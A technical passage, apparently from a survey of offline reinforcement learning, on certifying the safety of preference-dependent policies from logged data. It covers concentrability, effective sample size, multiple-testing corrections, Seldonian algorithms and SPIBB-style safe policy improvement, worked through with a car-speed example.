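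Users with different weights w have different best policies, so C* depends on w. In the car example, C* is 1.02 for every w below 0.5 and 50 for every w above 0.5. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, the sample size that suffices for a given accuracy is proportional to C*, so the sufficient sample is about 49 times as large for users with w above 0.5. An improvement over the logging policy can sometimes be guaranteed even when C* is infinite, although the survey says no algorithm can do so. For example, a log of slow and medium-speed trips can justify a switch from one speed to the other even if it contains nothing about fast driving.

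Serving every possible user from one log requires a small C for all policies. A logging policy that drove fast on half its trips would have C = 2, but its incident rate would be 0.16, well over the limit. The most varied logging policy within the limit drives fast on 28.6% of trips, which gives C = 3.5 and about 1,000 incidents in 10,000 trips, compared with 256 in the actual log. *A Tutorial* (2025) notes that the coefficient grows with the number of states even when the data is spread evenly over all states and actions.

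Nobody can compute these coefficients from the log alone, except in problems as simple as the car. The numerator is how often a policy that has never run would visit each state, which depends on transitions that the log may barely contain. The denominator is also hard to estimate, because if a state and action are missing from the log, their true frequency may be zero or one in 20,000, and the coefficient may be infinite or just large. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that C* also depends on the best policy, which is unknown. Satija and colleagues see no tractable way to estimate the all-policy version, because the set of possible visiting frequencies is so large.

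Ko and colleagues assume that the analyst knows an upper bound on C*. Such a guarantee depends on that bound being correct, and the operator has to justify the bound with knowledge from outside the log.

### Effective sample size

Analysts can compute the effective sample size directly from the importance ratios:

n_eff = (Σρᵢ)² / Σρᵢ².

The formula gives n if all ratios are equal and about 1 if one record dominates. *Lessons from Contextual Bandit Learning in a Customer Support Bot* (2019) describes this value as the number of full-information examples that the log contains for the new policy. Because the formula uses no costs or rewards, an operator can calculate the value for each proposed w before looking at outcomes.

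For the car, the average ratio is 1 and the average squared ratio is p²/0.02 + (1 − p)²/0.98. At p = 0.10, the average squared ratio is 1.327, so the 10,000 trips have an effective sample size of about 10,000/1.327 ≈ 7,500. With 20 independent choices of speed per trip, the average squared ratio rises to 1.327²⁰ ≈ 285, and the effective sample size falls to about 35.

| Share of fast driving (p) | C^π | Effective trips, one decision | Effective trips, 20 decisions |
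|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.02 | 9,800 | 6,700 |
| 0.02 (logging policy) | 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.10 | 5 | 7,500 | 35 |
| 0.25 | 12.5 | 2,700 | below 1 |
| 0.90 | 45 | 250 | below 1 |

C^π is the same for one decision as for 20 because it compares frequencies step by step. With 20 decisions and p = 0.10, the corresponding ratio for whole trajectories is 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) explains that the gap between the two ratios can be exponential. Methods that work with individual states and actions can use the smaller ratio, but they need a cost for each step. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) studies a log that records only whether all the steps of a trajectory succeeded. In that setting, the number of trajectories needed grows exponentially with their length, even when state-action coverage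 is constant.

The table uses averages over many logs, and a single log can look better than it is. At p = 0.10, the new policy drives fast on five or more of the 20 stretches in about 4% of its trips. Two thirds of the logs contain no such trip. In a typical one of these, the formula gives an effective sample size of about 420 instead of 35, because the trips that would have lowered the figure are missing.

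The extreme case is the log without any fast trips, where every ratio for p = 0.9 is 0.1. Because the ratios are equal, the effective sample size is 10,000, the maximum possible. A high effective sample size therefore means little unless the average ratio is also close to 1, although a low one is still a reliable warning.

### What medical studies report

Effective sample sizes in published medical work are often very small. In *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026) evaluated learned treatment policies on the records of 500 intensive-care patients, but the effective sample size was between 1.0 and 2.7 patients. Even a network trained only to imitate the clinicians reached 2.46, because small differences between its behaviour and the estimate of clinicians' behaviour compound over successive four-hour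 steps.

Pei and colleagues combined the reweighted records with a model, as doubly robust estimators do, and reported that their main policy improved on the clinicians by 0.214 on a scale from −1 to 1. But they also estimated a value of 1.136 for one of their comparison policies, which is higher than any policy can achieve. With an effective sample size of about two patients, almost all the information in such estimates has to come from the model.

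Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, varied the number of decisions for the same patients. On a validation set of about 2,750 intensive-care stays, the highest effective sample size was about 80 with one-hour steps and above 350 with eight-hour steps. Longer steps give a policy fewer chances to differ from the clinicians. Sun and Tang also found that estimated survival was close to 100% for the policies with the smallest effective samples and lower for the others. This is to be expected because about 94% of the patients survived, so if an estimate is based on only five patients, there is a 73% chance that all five survived. Picking the policy with the highest estimate therefore favours policies with little evidence behind them. Sun and Tang required a minimum effective sample size, which they had to choose by hand.

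Effective sample size can also be small when horizons are short. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, modelled stroke treatment with two decisions per patient and found an effective sample size of 0.21%, or about 94 of 44,894 patients. The most common treatment in the stroke registry was 35 times as frequent as the rarest.

A policy that always takes one definite action loses records especially fast. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018) explains that importance sampling then keeps only the few patients whose whole treatment matches the policy. *Case-based off-policy policy evaluation using prototype learning* (2021) shows that this can produce absurd estimates, in which never giving sepsis patients any drugs looks better than what the clinicians did. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning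 for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) explains that clinicians rarely withhold treatment from critically ill patients, so the records of most patients who died get a weight near zero, and their deaths hardly count against the policy.

### Two worlds with the same log

A better estimator can reduce these problems, but no estimator can supply information about actions missing from the log. Suppose the logging policy never drives fast, and consider two possible worlds in which slow driving has an incident rate of 0.02. Fast driving is safe in world A, with a rate of 0.05, and unsafe in world B, with a rate of 0.30.

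The probability of a log is the product of the probabilities of its actions and outcomes. No log contains a fast trip, so each log has the same probability in world A as in world B. Any procedure that takes the log as its input therefore certifies fast driving equally often in both worlds, however many slow trips the log contains. A valid procedure may certify fast driving in world B with probability at most δ. With δ = 0.05, it fails to certify fast driving at least 95% of the time in world A too, although fast driving is safe there. An analyst could do as well by ignoring the log and issuing a certificate at random 5% of the time.

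The Bayesian interpretation of δ does not avoid this problem. If the analyst's beliefs about slow and fast driving are independent, a log of slow driving does not change the belief about fast driving, so a safety certificate for fast driving would reflect only the prior.

Actions that are rare rather than missing cause a milder version of the problem. If the logging policy takes an action on average once in 10,000 trips, a log of 10,000 trips has a 37% chance of containing no examples of it. Logs that do contain examples usually contain too few. After ten trials without an incident, the incident rate could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence. Getting below the 10% limit takes 29 incident-free trials, or about 290,000 trips on average. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which identifies the most powerful test for a given error rate, no valid procedure could certify such an action from more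 than about 7% of the 10,000-trip logs, even if the action never caused incidents.

Published lower bounds use similar constructions. The proof in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) compares two nearly identical environments that differ at a rarely logged state. *Nearly Horizon-Free Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2022) gives a lower bound of order 1/(d_m ε²) trajectories for estimating a policy's value, where ε is the permitted error and d_m is the probability of visiting the rarest state-action pair. In the worst case, an action that is 100 times rarer therefore requires a log 100 times longer.

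These results assume coverage. *The Curse of Passive Data Collection in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Lee and colleagues, 2021) studies how good coverage can be when someone must choose the logging policy without knowing the environment. It uses the example of a combination lock, in which only one sequence of actions leads to the reward. With S states, A actions and H steps, finding a policy within ε of the best takes on the order of A^min(S−1, H)/ε² trajectories, even with the best logging policy, which is to choose actions at random. With two actions, 20 steps and at least 21 states, A^min(S−1, H) is about a million. Using a logging policy that is already nearly optimal doesn't help either. A harm that occurs only after one particular sequence of actions would be just as hard to find in a log.

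Finding good policies for new weights is much easier when the system can experiment. Wu and colleagues let an algorithm explore before it knows any user's weights. They prove that about min(d, S)·H³SA/ε² trajectories, where d is the number of objectives, are enough to find a near-best policy for every later w, so the number needed grows only polynomially with the horizon H. But the system has to try harmful actions to learn about them, and an operator who has only a fixed log cannot explore.

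### Assumptions that get around the argument

The two-world argument works because nothing connects the incident rate of fast driving to the logged data. An analyst who has a reason to rule out world B can still reach a conclusion.

One such reason is smoothness, meaning that similar actions have similar incident rates. Suppose the log supports an incident rate of at most 0.03 at 50 km/h, and engineers can show that each additional km/h adds at most 0.002. Then the rate at 70 km/h is at most 0.07, and the rate stays within the safety limit up to 85 km/h. The bound gets looser as speeds move further from those in the log, and the 0.002 has to come from engineering knowledge because the log has no trips at the higher speeds.

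A linear model is riskier because it extrapolates without widening its uncertainty as it moves away from the data. If the logged rates are 0.020 at 40 km/h and 0.031 at 50 km/h, a straight line predicts 0.075 at 90 km/h, which is under the limit. A rate proportional to the square of speed fits the same two points to within rounding and reaches 0.101, just over the limit. In longer problems, even a correct linear model does not replace coverage, since Xiao and colleagues prove that their exponential bound also holds when values are linear in known features. *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Policy Evaluation in Fixed-Horizon Offline RL* (2025) shows that if concentrability is also bounded, about C⁵H⁷d³/ε² trajectories suffice, where d is now the number of features. This number is polynomial, but for C = 5, H = 20 and d = 10 the numerator alone is about 4 × 10¹⁵. Nonlinear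 models can be even worse. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves that in large state spaces, good concentrability is not enough even when combined with a class of functions that contains the true values.

With a simulator, the analyst can sample fast driving directly, and Xiao and colleagues note that the required number of samples becomes polynomial. Suppose 2,000 simulated fast trips give an incident rate of 0.05. Hoeffding's margin is 0.027. If the simulator's rate is known to be within 0.02 of the real one, the real rate is at most 0.05 + 0.027 + 0.02 = 0.097. The analyst needs separate evidence for the 0.02 limit, because the simulated trips cannot establish it.

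The least demanding assumption is a known worst case. If a trip can have at most one incident, the analyst can count every fast trip as an incident, as the mirrored bound does. From 10,000 slow trips with an observed incident rate of 0.02, Hoeffding's bound on the rate for slow driving is 0.032. A policy that drives fast on a share p of trips then has an expected incident rate of at most 0.032(1 − p) + p. This stays under 0.10 up to p = 0.07, so an operator can certify a little fast driving without having seen any. If engineers can rule out a rate above 0.5 for fast driving, p can rise to about 14%. With 20 choices per trip, a single fast stretch may lead to states that the log doesn't contain, so the worst case has to cover the whole trip. The car may then drive fast on only about one stretch in 280.

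## Certifying many preferences from one log

A service with adjustable preferences has a different policy for each setting, so it has to certify many policies, usually from the same log. The bounds described so far limit the error to δ for one policy that the analyst fixed before looking at the data. But people often choose a setting after seeing which ones passed.

### One candidate, one test

The usual way to certify a single learned policy is to split the log. In their paper on policy improvement, Thomas and colleagues put a fifth of the trajectories in a training set and the rest in a test set. The algorithm uses the training set to find one candidate policy and the test set to compute a confidence bound for it. It returns the candidate if the bound meets the requirement and No Solution Found otherwise. In their 2017 paper, Thomas and colleagues call algorithms with this kind of guarantee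 Seldonian. HC-RLHF, which trains language models under a limit on harm, follows the same two steps.

The guarantee comes entirely from the test, so the search can use any learning method. But candidates chosen without regard to the test will often fail it. Thomas and colleagues therefore use the training set to predict each candidate's bound on the test set, and they pick the policy with the highest estimated return among those they expect to pass. When data are scarce, the search tends to find policies that look excellent on the training set but fail the test. Mixing the candidate with the original policy, in proportions set by cross-validation, reduces this problem. In mountain car, it cut the number of trajectories needed for a certified improvement from 900 to 400.

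In 200 simulated trials of diabetes treatment, Thomas and colleagues' Seldonian algorithm never returned a policy that made low blood sugar more common. A standard algorithm often did, although its reward function penalised low blood sugar.

Splitting the log loses some precision. With 8,000 of the car's 10,000 trips in the test set, Hoeffding's bound can certify policies up to about p = 0.083. If a policy is fixed in advance, the bound can use the whole log and certify up to p = 0.090.

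Let a_w(D) be the policy that the algorithm returns for preference weight w. The guarantee is

Pr(g(a_w(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ, for each w separately.

So δ applies only to one run with one candidate. It does not bound the probability that at least one of a₀.₁(D), a₀.₂(D) and so on exceeds the limit.

### More candidates on the same test data

Thomas and colleagues use two policies to explain the problem. If an algorithm tests both on the same data and returns one that passes, it errs whenever it wrongly passes either, so its error rate can be as high as 2δ. With k policies, the rate can reach kδ.

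For example, suppose 20 users each want to drive fast on a different road. All 20 policies are slightly over the limit, and the test has a 5% chance of wrongly passing each one. On average, one of the 20 users gets a false certificate. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false certificate is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Each user's own risk is still 5%, as long as they chose the road without looking at the test results. But the operator can no longer claim with 95% confidence that every certified setting is safe.

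The combined error is sometimes smaller. If the 20 users differ only in how often they drive fast, all the tests depend on the same two estimated incident rates. A log that makes fast driving look too safe does so for all 20 policies, so the mistakes mostly occur together and the combined error stays close to δ.

Thomas and colleagues also describe Daedalus, an algorithm that repeatedly deploys its best certified policy, collects more trajectories and tests a new candidate. They stated that the probability of accepting at least one bad policy over k rounds was at most 2δ. Thomas (2017) corrected this limit to kδ, capped at 1, in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*. With δ = 0.05 and ten rounds, the limit rises from 10% to 50%. Thomas leaves open whether a slightly lower limit of 1 − (1 − δ)^k, or 40% in this example, also holds, because the rounds share training data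 and so are not independent.

Daedalus discards its test data each time it accepts a new policy. A variant, Daedalus2, keeps the data, so the same trajectories can influence the choice of the next candidate and then be used to test it. Thomas and colleagues recommend this variant because its test set keeps growing and they expect the truncated bound to be conservative enough to outweigh the added error. In their experiments, false certificates occurred less than 0.6% of the time in mountain car and never in the other two problems. However, performance rose steadily in those experiments, so most candidates were probably real improvements, which cannot be falsely certified. If users asked for faster driving, more candidates would be close to the limit or over it.

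### Trying settings until one passes

A user who wants to drive fast might get No Solution Found, move the slider a little and try again until some setting passes. This is worse than 20 users trying one setting each, because this user ends up with the policy the test got wrong. If all 20 settings are unsafe and the test's mistakes are independent, the user gets an unsafe car with a certificate in 64% of logs, although the operator advertises 5%.

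The error also depends on what the user sees after a failure. If the user follows a fixed plan and learns only that a setting failed, the test data don't affect which setting comes next, and kδ still limits the error. If the user also sees the bound, for instance 0.104 against a limit of 0.10, the next setting can depend on the test data. A valid correction then has to count every setting the user might have reached, which can be far more than the k settings tried. Operators should therefore show only whether a setting passed.

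### Splitting δ over a grid of weights

A simple remedy is to choose N settings of w in advance and test each at error level δ/N. The probability of any false certificate is then at most δ, so users can choose freely among the settings that pass. Kuzborskij, Vernade and colleagues (2021), in *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting*, point out that this only adds ln N to the logarithmic term of a bound. Hoeffding's margin becomes

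b √((ln N + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

The table gives the price for the car at δ = 0.05, using all 10,000 trips for policies fixed in advance.

| Settings (N) | Margin compared with one test | Data needed for the same margin | Highest certifiable p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 times | 0.090 |
| 10 | 1.3 | 1.8 times | 0.073 |
| 1,000 | 1.8 | 3.3 times | 0.057 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.4 | 5.6 times | 0.046 |

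Other bounds loosen more. With 1,000 settings, the last term of the empirical Bernstein bound, which contains the largest importance ratio, grows by a factor of 2.9. The margin of a t-test grows by a factor of about 2.4, and the test then relies on the normal approximation at an error level of 1 in 20,000, so far out in the tail that the approximation is least trustworthy.

Splitting δ is still much better than trusting raw estimates. Kuzborskij and colleagues compared ways of choosing among three policies on eight real data sets. Choosing the policy with the highest lower bound earned an average reward of about 0.9 on every data set, while choosing the one with the highest doubly robust estimate earned between 0.21 and 0.91.

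An operator who does not know how many settings users will request can test the k-th setting at level δ/(k(k + 1)). These levels never add up to more than δ, however many settings users request. The Hoeffding margin for the tenth request is 1.6 times as wide as for a single test at level δ, and for the thousandth it is 2.4 times as wide.

The operator can sometimes avoid splitting δ by using fixed-sequence testing. The service tests its settings in an order fixed in advance, from the slowest car to the fastest, each at the full δ, and stops at the first failure. It can certify an unsafe setting only if the first unsafe one in the order passes its test, which happens with probability at most δ. For the car, this method certifies every setting up to about p = 0.09, even with 1,000 settings on the list. But a chance failure early in the order prevents the service from certifying any later setting,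 and with several objectives there may be no natural order from safe to dangerous.

### Between the grid points

A certificate for two neighbouring weights does not cover the weights between them. Suppose the car has three options. Slow driving has comfort 1, speed 0 and an incident rate of 0.02. A motorway route has comfort 0, speed 1 and an incident rate of 0.05. A shortcut through a school zone has comfort 0.55, speed 0.55 and an incident rate of 0.30. With weight w on speed and 1 − w on comfort, the options score 1 − w, w and 0.55 respectively, so the shortcut is best when w is between 0.45 and 0.55.

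A service that tests the weights 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1 finds only slow driving and the motorway, and with enough data it certifies all six settings. A user who then sets w = 0.5 gets a car that takes the shortcut and has three times the permitted incident rate. A finer grid would catch this shortcut, but not one that scores 0.5001 on both objectives, because that shortcut is best only when w is within 0.0001 of 0.5.

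The operator can avoid the gap by rounding each user's weight, w, to the nearest certified setting, which lowers the user's score very little. When the objectives lie between 0 and 1, moving w by 0.0005 changes any policy's score by at most 0.0005, so the policy for the nearest of 1,000 evenly spaced settings scores within about 0.001 of the best. The best achievable score changes continuously with w, even though the cost of the best policy can jump.

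### Shortlists

When there are many candidates and the data is noisy, either splitting the log or splitting δ can leave too little power to certify anything. *CSPI-MT* (2024), a method for policies that act when a score exceeds a cutoff, is a compromise between the two. It chooses several cutoffs on one part of the data and tests them together on the other, because a single candidate often fails the safety test.

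*SNPL* (Cho, Pop and colleagues, 2025) uses the same data to choose policies and to test them. In its application, a company wanted text messages to keep more users without raising delivery costs by more than 50%. There were 2,949 candidate policies, which roughly traced the possible trade-offs between the two outcomes, and about 13,000 records for both steps. Testing every policy on both outcomes meant dividing an error level of 0.1 among 5,898 bounds.

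Their algorithm instead shortlists policies, at most ten in this experiment. It adds random noise to each policy's bound before comparing it with a threshold, so no single record has much influence on the shortlist. Because the shortlist depends so weakly on chance features of the data, the algorithm can test those policies on the same records at a slightly stricter error level, here about 0.08 instead of 0.1. This roughly halves the logarithm in the margin. The method found a certifiable policy up to 300% more often than the alternatives, and neither it nor the full correction produced a false certificate in the experiments.

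The saving comes from not certifying policies that nobody will use, which suits a company that wants one policy. The approach helps less when thousands of users each want a different trade-off, because a user whose policy is not on the shortlist gets the old policy.

### Fresh test data

If each candidate has its own test data, earlier results can influence the next candidate without invalidating its test. Each certificate then has at most a δ chance of being false, however users choose their settings. The chance that at least one is false still grows with the number of certificates, as in the erratum.

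Dividing the 8,000 test trips among ten users this way leaves each test with 800 trips, of which about 16 are fast. Hoeffding's margin grows by a factor of √10, or about 3.2, compared with 1.3 for splitting δ ten ways, and the highest certifiable p falls to about 0.033.

Data from deployment is more useful because the certified policies that collect it may already be closer to what users want. In mountain car with 200 trajectories, Daedalus2 reached an average return between 0.7 and 0.86 with the t-test and bootstrap, while a single batch from the original policy led to about 0.6. But a service cannot collect this data before its first deployment.

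### Bounds for every policy at once

The analyst can also bound the cost of every policy in a class, so that the bound holds whichever policy a user's weights select. If the class is finite, the calculation is the same as for the grid. With 20 states and two actions, there are 2²⁰ deterministic policies, about a million, and Hoeffding's margin grows by a factor of 2.4. With 1,000 states, it grows by a factor of 15.

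There are infinitely many randomised policies, but the analyst can certify a grid of values of p and add a small allowance for the gaps between them. This works because expected cost changes gradually with behaviour, even when it jumps with w. For the one-decision car, changing p by 0.01 changes the expected cost by at most 0.01, whatever the incident rates are. For a trip with 20 choices, the allowance can be 20 times as large.

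Kuzborskij and colleagues note that such uniform bounds are conservative because they must hold for the worst policy in the class. They mention PAC-Bayes bounds as a less conservative alternative. PAC-Bayes bounds hold for all probability distributions over the policies at once, but they limit only the average cost of a policy drawn at random from a distribution, so an individual policy can still exceed the limit.

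Bounding the environment instead of the policies often works better. The car's environment has only two unknown numbers, the incident rates of slow and fast driving. From 9,800 slow and 200 fast trips, with half of δ for each, Hoeffding's inequality gives upper limits of 0.034 and 0.396. If both limits hold, every policy satisfies

cost ≤ 0.034(1 − p) + 0.396p.

This bound is under 0.10 for p up to about 0.18, twice the largest p that the reweighted Hoeffding bound could certify for a single policy. Exact binomial limits raise the largest p to about 0.22. The guarantee covers all values of p at once, so users can try any number of settings and see the bound for each without raising the chance of error. The analyst also doesn't need to split the log.

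In a problem with more states, the analyst needs bounds on the cost and the transition probabilities for every state and action. The environments that satisfy all these bounds form a confidence set, which contains the true environment with probability at least 1 − δ. A policy passes if its cost is under the limit in every environment in the set. Multi-objective SPIBB, a method for improving on the logging policy, uses related reasoning.

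How conservative the guarantee must be depends on the log's coverage and the number of steps. The log in the ring-road example has only two fast ring-road trips. Hoeffding's margin for their incident rate is above 1, so the set includes environments in which every such trip ends in an incident. Errors in the transition probabilities also accumulate over steps. If the estimates can misplace 1% of the probability at each step, the estimated chance of an incident over 20 steps can be wrong by up to 0.20, twice the limit.

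### When the algorithm chooses the data

The algorithm of Wu and colleagues, which explores before it knows any user's weights, has a guarantee that covers every preference at once. They call the approach preference-free exploration and require that

Pr(for all w: V*(w) − V(π_w; w) ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ,

where π_w is the policy that the algorithm returns for weights w, V(π_w; w) is its score for that user, and V*(w) is the best possible score. All weights are inside one probability statement.

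During exploration, the algorithm sets all the weights to zero and rewards the agent only with a bonus, which is larger for states and actions it has visited less often. The agent therefore explores where it has the least data. When a user later provides w, the algorithm uses the recorded transitions to plan for that user's weighted reward.

The number of trajectories that is enough grows in proportion to the number of objectives, up to the number of states, so serving every weighting of five objectives takes about five times as many as serving a single objective. Wu and colleagues also prove that, apart from logarithmic factors, no algorithm can improve on their result by more than a factor of H, the number of steps. Their proof covers the infinitely many weights with a finite grid. A grid works here, though it did not in the shortcut example, because the guarantee concerns the score, which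 changes gradually with w. The theorem does not limit a separate cost, so a policy within ε of the best for a user with w = 0.9 may still drive fast on every trip.

An operator with a fixed log has to skip the exploration. Running the planning step alone would be dangerous because that step adds a bonus for rarely recorded actions. During exploration the bonus shrinks as visits accumulate, but with a fixed log it stays large and favours the actions with the least evidence.

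Some operators can influence the log before it is final. Zhu and Kveton (2021), in *Safe Data Collection for Offline and Online Policy Learning*, look for the logging policy that explores most while earning at least a given share of the current policy's reward. Suppose the current policy takes three actions with probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and the share is 80%. The common practice of mixing in uniformly random actions raises the smallest probability to 0.205. Zhu and Kveton instead keep 80% of each probability and add the remaining 0.2 to the least likely actions, which gives 0.26, 0.26 and 0.48. Both methods help every future user, whatever their preferences, because they lower the largest importance ratio that any later policy could have. For one-step decisions, that ratio falls from 10 under the current policy to 4.9 with uniform mixing and 3.8 with Zhu and Kveton's method.

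### Shifts declared in advance

A guarantee can also cover a change that the analyst describes beforehand. *Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift* (Giguere, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) does this for classifiers whose population changes after training. Its method, Shifty, requires the user to specify a range for each group's future share of the population. It assumes that only these shares change and that people within each group remain statistically the same.

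Shifty splits the data and chooses one candidate, like other Seldonian algorithms. For each possible mix of groups, it reweights the test records to match that mix and computes an upper bound on unfairness. It returns the candidate only if the highest of these bounds is acceptable. It does not need to split δ among the mixes, because only one mix will be true, and the highest bound is at least as high as that mix's bound.

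The same method can give a safety guarantee for a car whose behaviour is fixed. Suppose the car has an incident rate of 0.05 by day and 0.15 at night, and 20% of its 10,000 logged trips were at night. The operator declares that this share will stay between 10% and 30%. The worst case is 30%, where the expected incident rate is 0.08. Night trips then have a ratio of 1.5, and Hoeffding's bound is about 0.098, just under the limit. If the share rises to 60%, the expected incident rate is 0.11 and the guarantee no longer applies.

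Giguere and colleagues tested Shifty on US census data from 1994, training classifiers to predict high incomes without racial bias and then changing the proportion of men and women. With δ = 0.05, fewer than 5% of its classifiers were unfair after the shift. Ordinary Seldonian algorithms met the fairness requirement before the shift but frequently violated it after it. Shifty needed slightly more data to avoid returning No Solution Found, and it often returned that answer for some fairness constraints when the user declared ranges instead of exact proportions. A replication by Buchner, Schutte and colleagues, in *[Re] Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift*, supported the fairness guarantee but could not confirm the original claim that accuracy does not suffer.

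This kind of guarantee covers a change in who uses the system, as long as the system treats users as before. If people who travel at night also choose a higher weight on speed, the incident rate within the night group changes too, which violates Shifty's assumption. The operator then has to test the policy for each offered weight across the whole declared range for the share of night travelers, and the rules for testing many policies apply again.

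## Safe policy improvement over the logged policy

An operator who cannot certify every policy that users might select can limit the selection instead. The preference weights then choose only among policies that resemble the logging policy wherever the log has few records. This approach, known as safe policy improvement, also swaps the cost limit for a comparison. An algorithm has to return a policy π that satisfies

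Pr(V(π) ≥ V(π₀) − ζ) ≥ 1 − δ,

where π₀ is the logging policy and ζ is the largest loss in value that the operator accepts. The comparison suits logged data, because the log always contains plenty of evidence about the policy that produced it. But a car that is no worse than a dangerous car may be dangerous too.

### Staying close to the logging policy

The simplest method is to mix the old policy with the new one. In high confidence policy improvement (HCPI), Thomas and colleagues search among policies of the form

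απ + (1 − α)π₀,

where α lies between 0 and 1. With α = 0.5, an action that the logging policy takes with probability 0.4 ends up with a probability between 0.2 and 0.7, whatever π is. For a user who wants to drive fast on every trip, the mixture drives fast with probability 0.02 + 0.98α, and its largest importance ratio is 1 + 49α instead of 50.

HCPI uses the same α in every state, however many records the log has there. In the ring-road example, the log contains 198 fast trips in the city and two on the ring road, yet mixing raises the share of fast driving equally on both. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (2017), or SPIBB, decides separately for each state and action whether the new policy may differ from the logging policy. It estimates a model of the environment from the recorded frequencies and lists every state-action pair with at most N∧ records, where N∧ is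 a threshold set by the operator. The new policy must keep the logging policy's probability for the listed pairs. In each state, SPIBB gives all the remaining probability to the unlisted action with the highest estimated value. It then recomputes the values and repeats until the policy stops changing.

With N∧ = 50, only fast driving on the ring road falls below the threshold. The new policy may take the ring road on every trip, but it must drive fast on exactly 2% of those trips. If it always takes the ring road, it will make fast ring-road trips 100 times as often as the logging policy did, because the rule doesn't limit how often the car takes that road. The log can support an estimate for this policy, since the 100 recorded ring-road trips had the same mix of speeds.

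A looser variant lets the new policy take rare actions less often than the logged policy did, but never more often. *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* (Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues, 2022) reports that this variant outperformed the strict version in the original benchmarks but has no proof of safety.

SPIBB treats an action with 50 records as unknown and one with 51 as known. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, replace the threshold with a budget. Their method, Soft-SPIBB, requires in every state s that

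Σ e(s, a) · |π(a|s) − π₀(a|s)| ≤ ε, summed over the actions a.

Here ε is the budget and e(s, a) is an error bound that shrinks with the number of records N(s, a). With S states and A actions, one version is

e(s, a) = √((2/N(s, a)) · ln(2SA/δ)).

For the car with δ = 0.05, the error is 0.03 for slow driving and 0.21 for fast driving, so moving a share m of trips from slow to fast uses 0.24m of the error budget. A budget of 0.05 allows moving up to 21% of trips. If the log had only two fast trips, the same budget would allow moving only about 2.4%.

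The budget alone does not guarantee an improvement. Nadjahi and colleagues also require the policy to be "advantageous", which means that in every state its choices look at least as good on average as the logging policy's, assuming that the logging policy takes over afterwards. The guarantee then follows from an identity for the difference between two policies:

V(π) − V(π₀) = Σ n(s) Σ Q₀(s, a) · (π(a|s) − π₀(a|s)).

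The outer sum runs over states and the inner sum over actions. n(s) is the expected discounted number of visits π makes to s, and Q₀(s, a) is the return from taking action a and then following the logging policy. If the algorithm replaces Q₀ with its estimate, the inner sum cannot be negative, because the policy is advantageous. The estimate may be off by e(s, a) · v_max, where v_max is the largest absolute value a policy can have. The budget therefore limits the effect of the errors to ε · v_max per visit. Discounted visits add up to 1/(1 − γ), so the total loss is at most ε · v_max/(1 − γ).

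### A separate constraint for each objective

An operator could combine several objectives using the user's weights and run SPIBB on the weighted reward. The guarantee would then protect only the user's weighted score. Suppose a user puts 0.5 on speed, 0.1 on comfort and 0.4 on avoiding incidents. Compared with the logging policy, a car that always drives fast gains 0.49 from speed and loses 0.098 from comfort and 0.11 from incidents. The score rises by 0.28, so the car passes even though its incident rate rises from 0.0256 to 0.30. More data would not help, because the score really is higher. If a user puts no weight on incidents, the guarantee would not limit the incident rate at all.

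Satija and colleagues give the general form of this argument and use the weights only in the goal. Their algorithm, multi-objective SPIBB (MO-SPIBB), maximises w₁V₁(π) + w₂V₂(π) + … among policies that satisfy

Pr(V_k(π) − V_k(π₀) > −ζ for every objective k) > 1 − δ.

To find such a policy, the algorithm solves a small linear program in each state. It chooses the action probabilities π(a|s) that

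- maximise Σ π(a|s) · Q_w(s, a),
- subject to Σ e(s, a) · |π(a|s) − π₀(a|s)| ≤ ε,
- and Σ π(a|s) · A_k(s, a) ≥ 0 for every objective k.

Q_w is the weighted value of each action under the current policy, according to the estimated model. A_k(s, a) is the estimated advantage, which is how much the car would gain or lose on objective k by taking action a once in state s and otherwise following the logging policy. Adding a variable for each action makes the absolute values linear. After solving the program in every state, the algorithm recomputes Q_w and repeats. A solution always exists because the logging policy meets all the constraints.

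With a single objective, maximising the value already ensures that the advantage is not negative. With several, a policy can raise the weighted value while lowering one of its parts, so each objective needs its own constraint. Satija and colleagues state that with probability at least 1 − δ, for every state s and objective k,

V_k(π; s) − V_k(π₀; s) ≥ −ε · v_max/(1 − γ).

This guarantee can still hold when users change their preferences. It fails only if the estimates for the logging policy are too inaccurate, and their accuracy does not depend on the preference weights w. Users can therefore try any number of values of w without raising the failure probability δ, as they can with confidence sets that hold for every preference. Each new w requires another run, which took about five seconds in the smaller of the two experiments. Adding objectives also carries a very small statistical penalty,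 because all objectives share the same uncertain transitions.

### How large a loss the guarantee permits

The values of two policies can differ by at most 2v_max. The permitted loss equals this limit when ε/(1 − γ) = 2. Both of Satija and colleagues' experiments use γ = 0.99, so the guarantee rules out no possible loss once ε is 0.02 or more. At ε = 0.1, the permitted loss is five times the limit.

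The main grid-world experiment used ε = 0.01, 0.1 and 1. The cost is one point for every step in a pit, and its discounted total lies between 0 and 100. Even ε = 0.01 is too large for this cost, because with v_max = 100 it permits a loss of 100, which is the whole range. To guarantee at most 0.2 extra points, an operator would need ε = 0.00002.

The log also has to be large enough for the budget to allow any change. Satija and colleagues bound the error in the estimated transition probabilities by

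e(s, a) = √((2/N(s, a)) · ln(2SA · 2^S/δ)).

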